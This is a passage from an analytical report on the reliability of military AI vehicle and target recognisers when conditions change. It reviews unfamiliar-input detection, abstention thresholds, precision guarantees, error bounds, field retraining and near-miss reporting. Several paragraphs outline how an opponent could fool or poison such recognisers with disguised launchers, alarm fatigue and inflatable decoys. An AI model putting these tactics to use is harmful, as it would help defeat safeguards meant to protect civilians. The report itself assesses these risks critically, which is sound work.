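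| Real, from a similar angle | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, from a steeper angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of small objects, or pure noise | 100% | No correct answer exists |

The share of images flagged as unfamiliar was a poor guide to accuracy. When noise was removed from the simulated images, about half or more of them were flagged, but the models still classified nearly all of them correctly. A smaller share of the real images was flagged, but the models made more errors on them. At the steeper angle, the model with the most flagged images was also the most accurate, though that test had only 114 images of two vehicle types.

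The flags were more useful for individual images. One model correctly classified 76% of the unflagged real images from the similar angle, but only 52% of the flagged ones. Discarding its answers on flagged images would have removed 194 of its 417 errors, but also 212 correct answers. On the simulated images without noise, the same rule would have removed 16 errors and 875 correct answers.

A threshold set in one place may not suit another, and published detection rates can hide this because researchers often choose the threshold after seeing the scores in the new conditions. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026), a paper on identifying radio transmitters by their signals, reports one false-acceptance rate for a threshold chosen on the test data and another for a threshold set beforehand on the original data. A military buyer should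 ask for the second kind of rate, because an army can't see the scores from new conditions in advance.

The detector may also be measuring the ground around a vehicle rather than the vehicle itself. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* blanked out the centre of radar images of ten military vehicles, leaving only a thin frame of ground. A network trained and tested on these frames still identified the missing vehicle 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A foundation model trained on radar images did so 79% of the time. If a recogniser's internal numbers describe the ground this well, the detector might miss a new type of vehicle in a familiar field and raise an alarm for a well-known tank on new ground.

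Removing the background from images may help. In a test on civilian vehicles in new surroundings, accuracy rose from 22.8% to 30.8% when the network was given only the vehicle. The study did not test this change on a detector of unfamiliar inputs.

A score of this kind cannot detect that the correct answer has changed, because it depends only on the image. The coalition partner's Russian tanks and the school in a former naval building would both look familiar. An opponent can exploit this by making a launcher look like an ordinary lorry. An opponent can also drive odd but harmless vehicles past the sensor until the operators tire of the alarms and switch them off.

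### Abstention

Abstention means that a system gives no answer when its confidence is below a set level. *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (Padmanaban and Feng, 2026) describes a civilian classifier that sorts vehicles overtaking cyclists into six types and returns "unknown" when its confidence is below 60%. Padmanaban and Feng tested it on a street in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and then on footage from other places, without retraining it or changing the threshold.

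The largest change was for minivans. The software abstained on 3 of 126 minivans in Ann Arbor (2.4%) and 4 of 16 elsewhere (25%). Padmanaban and Feng attribute the drop in performance on minivans almost entirely to abstention rather than wrong labels. Their counts only partly support this, because the share of wrong labels also rose, from 8 of 126 (6%) to 3 of 16 (19%). With only 16 minivans outside Ann Arbor, both increases are uncertain.

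The totals for all six types are firmer:

| | Ann Arbor | Other places |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 3,805 | 311 |
| Correct label | 93.9% | 88.7% |
| Wrong label | 3.0% | 5.5% |
| No answer | 3.1% | 5.8% |

About half of the additional failures were refusals and the rest were wrong labels, so abstention reduced the effect of the move but did not prevent it. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated because the training data included 1,918 pictures cut from film of the same Ann Arbor street.

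A fixed confidence threshold also works only if the system's confidence falls when its accuracy does. The Air Force's missile recogniser was overconfident, so a 60% threshold would have let through nearly all its answers.

A stricter approach uses labelled examples to choose the threshold and guarantee a minimum precision. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this approach. Suppose the developers want at least 90% of a system's answers to be right. They count the errors on labelled examples that the system answers, then calculate the highest error rate that is still plausible. The system passes if that rate is 10% or less.

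If a system makes no errors on 29 test examples, an army can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below 10%. A system with a true error rate of 5% will make some errors in the test, so it needs 179 examples to have an 80% chance of passing. If the army wanted separate guarantees for 50 combinations of terrain and weather, with 95% confidence in all of them together, each combination would need 450 examples, or 22,500 in all. If the true error rate were 9%, closer to the 10% limit, each combination would need 13,407.

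Requiring a separate guarantee for each group can leave many groups without one. For one set of written requests, the team did not let the software merge requests from different everyday scenarios, which would have reduced the number of examples needed. On average, fewer than six of the 18 scenarios then had any guaranteed answers. An army might similarly be able to guarantee its recogniser's precision in open desert but not in any town.

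All these guarantees assume that the labelled examples resemble the inputs in use. Priye and colleagues broke this assumption in a test of a classifier that sorts written requests into categories. When they raised the share of requests that fit none of the categories to 30%, precision with the old threshold fell to 75.3%.

Because the researchers had set the new proportions themselves, they could reweight the old examples to match them exactly. This restored precision to 93.5%, but the system answered only 45.5% of requests. When they had to estimate the proportions, the system answered 68.7% of requests with a precision of 86.7%, which missed the 90% target. Out of 1,000 requests, the system would answer about 30 incorrectly with exact reweighting and about 90 with estimated reweighting.

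The military equivalent of an out-of-scope request is a type of vehicle the recogniser was not trained to recognise. An army would have to estimate how common such vehicles were, so the weaker of the two results is more realistic. Even that result may be optimistic, because reweighting requires some labelled examples of out-of-scope inputs.

Concept shift was harder to handle. The team simulated it by turning some of the classifier's confident correct answers into errors while leaving the requests unchanged. Reweighting couldn't help because the inputs had not changed. When the shift affected 5% of these answers, newly labelled examples brought precision back to 91.3%, but the system answered only about half of the requests. At 10%, no threshold passed and the system answered nothing.

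A monitor that checked the true answer for 5% of requests was slow to detect smaller changes. It detected a shift of 2.5% within 2,000 probes 11.3% of the time. Small changes are hard to distinguish from random variation. If an error rate rises from 5% to 7.5%, a monitor needs more than 500 checked answers for an 80% chance of detecting the increase, and the system keeps making the extra errors in the meantime.

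None of these experiments on abstention used military data or examined what happens to the unanswered cases. If a recogniser examines 10,000 images a day and answers 45.5% of them, someone has to look at the other 5,450. An intelligence office might manage that over a week, but a ship's crew under missile attack can't. When the recogniser answers "unknown", the crew has to decide without its help.

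### Estimating accuracy without labels

During a war, an army may have thousands of new images but hardly any correct answers to check an AI system's output against, so some methods try to estimate accuracy from the images alone. Mishra and Liu (2025) warn in *ODD* that many of these methods do well on average but overestimate accuracy when conditions have changed a lot, which is when an army would most need a reliable estimate.

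Their own method builds on a 2023 proposal by Rosenfeld and Garg and looks for a plausible worst case. They copy the recogniser and train the copy, called a critic, to agree with the original on the old images and disagree with it as often as possible on the new ones. If the critic can't find much to disagree about, the new images leave little room for error. The result is a ceiling:

error on new images ≤ error on old images + (critic's disagreement on new images − its disagreement on old images) + an allowance for sampling

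Suppose a recogniser is wrong on 5% of old images, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of old images and 20% of new ones. With 10,000 images of each kind, the allowance at 95% confidence is about 2.7 percentage points, so the error rate on the new images is at most about 26%. This bound is more useful than the older one by Ben-David and colleagues because it concerns one particular recogniser instead of every model of its type.

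Mishra and Liu improve on the 2023 method by giving less weight to disagreement about new images that resemble the old ones. They reason that a recogniser that did well on such images before should still do well on them. On several real datasets, their upper limits on the error were closer to the true error than the 2023 method's and remained reliable.

The ceiling holds only if the right answer for a given image is the same in both settings and the critic disagrees with the recogniser at least as much as the true answers do. Mishra and Liu justify the second assumption by pointing out that the truth is "not chosen adversarially" with respect to the recogniser.

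In war, an opponent who learns which vehicles the recogniser misreads can send mostly those, and the true error may then exceed the estimated ceiling. An opponent could also show the sensors ordinary vehicles for weeks, so that the army's estimate is correct when it is made, and then send the ones the recogniser misreads on the day of the attack. Giving less weight to familiar-looking images adds another risk, because the method would treat an image of a school in a former naval building as among the safest.

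Mishra and Liu used general benchmarks, but Rainey and colleagues' results suggest that disagreement between models could be informative on military images too. Rainey and colleagues trained 50 models with the same design and data, varying only their random starting points. On the images from the steeper angle, the least accurate model scored 10.5% and the most accurate 95.6%, so the two must have disagreed about most of the images. An army could have detected the problem by comparing their outputs, without labeling any images, but the comparison would not have shown which model was more accurate.

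### Retraining in the field

Maven's accuracy reportedly rose within days during its first trial. Retraining on fresh data may have helped, but the report does not separate the effect of the new data from that of other software changes.

Kuntz wants tactical commanders on a fast-changing battlefield to be able to judge when an algorithm's accuracy has fallen too low, and their units to be able to collect a new dataset and train a replacement on the spot. She acknowledges that this would require new equipment and new methods of analysis, and her report gives no example of a unit that has done it.

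Her account of the war in Ukraine shows why speed matters. Ukrainian operators first flew small drones over Russian targets and set off the explosives by remote control. After Russian forces jammed the link, the Ukrainians gave some drones software that recognised the target and detonated the explosives at a set distance. Changes in the appearance of Russian vehicles can cause that software to miss them, and retraining it once a year in another country would be of little use.

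Adding new training data can also make a recogniser worse at identifying objects that the new data leave out. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* tested this with 40 types of civilian vehicle. When the network was tested at an angle 45 degrees from the one it was trained on, its accuracy was 22.4%. The researchers then added training images from the new angle for most types but not for a few. Accuracy on those few fell to 9.0%, and the network mistook most of them for types it had seen from that angle.

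Units at war mainly film the enemy, which could make retraining on their images dangerous. A recogniser retrained on a week of overhead images of tanks and launchers, with no lorries or buses filmed from the same height, could become more likely to label civilian vehicles as military. Anyone who retrains a model on images from the front, such as those in Ukraine's Avengers collection, should also include civilian traffic that the same drones have filmed.

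The unit would also have to label its new images correctly. An analyst who has started to trust the recogniser may confirm its answers without checking them, and the next version would learn the mistakes of the last one. Kuntz describes a civilian form of this problem, which she calls feedback loop bias. A search engine moves up the pages that people click on, more people then click on them, and a slanted page can rise to the top.

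An opponent can also exploit this cycle of labeling and retraining. If he parks inflatable launchers in a field and the unit labels them as real, the new model will learn to recognize the decoys as launchers. Checking a sample of the labels on the ground, or with a different kind of sensor, would make this harder. The unit should also keep some of the checked images out of training and test the new model on them. If the model makes no errors on 100 independent images, the unit can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3%, at least in that week's conditions.

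### Limits on use

People can foresee some errors more easily than software can detect them. Kuntz's other proposals are meant to give soldiers and commanders the information they need to foresee such errors. She describes these proposals as a far from perfect solution and reports no trials of them, though she wants the Pentagon to use carefully measured wargames to test new ways of using AI.

Under a proposal for "dialable" confidence, each targeting algorithm would have a standard confidence level for identifying a target, which commanders could raise in specified circumstances. For example, if an algorithm is looking for targets on an isolated military base and the commander learns that pupils from a civilian school are visiting, the commander would require more certainty before accepting a target. This applies the rule that the required confidence should rise with the harm a false positive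 would cause.

The dial works only if a higher setting means fewer errors, which depends on calibration, and if someone tells the commander about the pupils. Raising the setting can also leave little for the software to do. When Priye and colleagues tested a language model that chooses which software tool to use, they could guarantee 80% precision for 79% of its choices, but 90% precision for only 17%. A commander who turned the dial up might get almost no targets and be tempted to turn it down again.

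Kuntz proposes that decision support systems show when an algorithm is in use and make its built-in assumptions available to users. For example, users of a tank recogniser might learn from a label that its training images came from winter exercises and that it treats every Russian tank as hostile. A soldier whose allies drive Russian tanks would see the problem at once, but a detector of unfamiliar inputs would not flag it.

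Kuntz wants soldiers to study the assumptions on such a label when they first learn to use the equipment and again before and after exercises, since she does not expect anyone to read it while a hypersonic missile is approaching. Some exercises would deliberately break an assumption, for example by giving a friendly force Russian tanks, and the soldiers would then discuss what had caused the algorithm's errors.

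Unlike general training against automation bias, this method teaches people where one particular algorithm fails. An army could test it by training half of its crews this way and then giving all of them an exercise with a broken assumption that none had seen before. If the trained crews noticed only the problems they had practised, the method would help little against new ones.

Kuntz would have the fighting unit, not only outside testers, do this review regularly. The unit knows the season, the allies and the enemy's latest tricks, but it is also under pressure to use the equipment it has. So she would also have the secretary of defense approve sensitive uses of algorithms in the rules of engagement before each operation.

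Approval of a target can also go out of date. Kuntz warns that if nobody keeps watching a target after it has been checked, civilians may move close to it. She suggests that algorithms that search for the best way to reach a goal should have to return to a person for instructions at regular points. Jamming could make that impossible, so a weapon using such an algorithm would also need a safe default, such as holding fire when it loses contact.

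### Reporting errors and near misses

A near miss is an error that somebody catches before it does harm. In the earlier example of a reviewer checking a recogniser's reports, there were four near misses for every false positive that reached the next stage. Near misses are also easier to learn from, because the image is still on the screen and nobody has been hurt. If the reviewer only clicks "reject", the developers may never find out that the recogniser mistakes a certain kind of lorry for a launcher.

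Civil aviation has long collected reports of mistakes and close calls. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can send them confidentially to a system that NASA runs. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. Separate investigators examine accidents to prevent future ones, and they publish their findings.

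People had noticed both the Patriot's identification faults and the changes to the school in Minab well before the accidents, but nobody acted on them. Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures, but it shared the interviews from its Minab investigation with very few officers. Maven's data tags could help developers trace the cause of an error if users reported it.

Secrecy explains part of the difference, since a list of a recogniser's failures would help an enemy fool it. But a military reporting system would not have to be public. It could warn every unit that uses the same model and keep the details classified.

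In *How to Keep Generative AI from Crashing in Combat*, Levinson (2025), a Space Force officer who used to run AI companies, proposes a small-scale method for language models. Each team would appoint one person who knows the subject well to check the model's output before anyone else uses it. That person would keep 20 to 50 test cases for each task and rerun them whenever the model or its instructions changed. If quality fell, the team would return to the previous version. The checker would also keep a record of past failures for their successor.

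Levinson's evidence comes from business, not a military trial. He recalls that when his company was monitoring Chinese social media in 2019, people began using new slang for a mysterious illness to get past the censors. The company's human checker noticed the change and caught posts that its models had missed or misread, but one success doesn't show how often such checkers fail.

The plan takes so few resources that almost any unit could try it, and it suits a platform such as Maven, where one model can replace another. However, the tests would catch only large changes. A model that makes no errors in 50 cases could still have an error rate of almost 6%, and one that makes none in 20 cases could have a rate of almost 14%. If an update made the model wrong in one case out of 20, a set of 20 cases would miss the problem more than a third of the time. A team that kept adjusting the model's instructions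 until the model got the same 50 cases right would also learn less from each repeat of the test.

Crew reports also leave out the errors that nobody notices. If a reviewer accepts the software's false positive, or if both miss a target, there is no near miss to report. Nor does the number of reports measure how often the software is wrong. If one unit reports 40 false alarms in a month and another reports five, the first may have worse software, more images to check or more conscientious reviewers. To tell these apart, both units would also have to record how many of the software's answers they checked.
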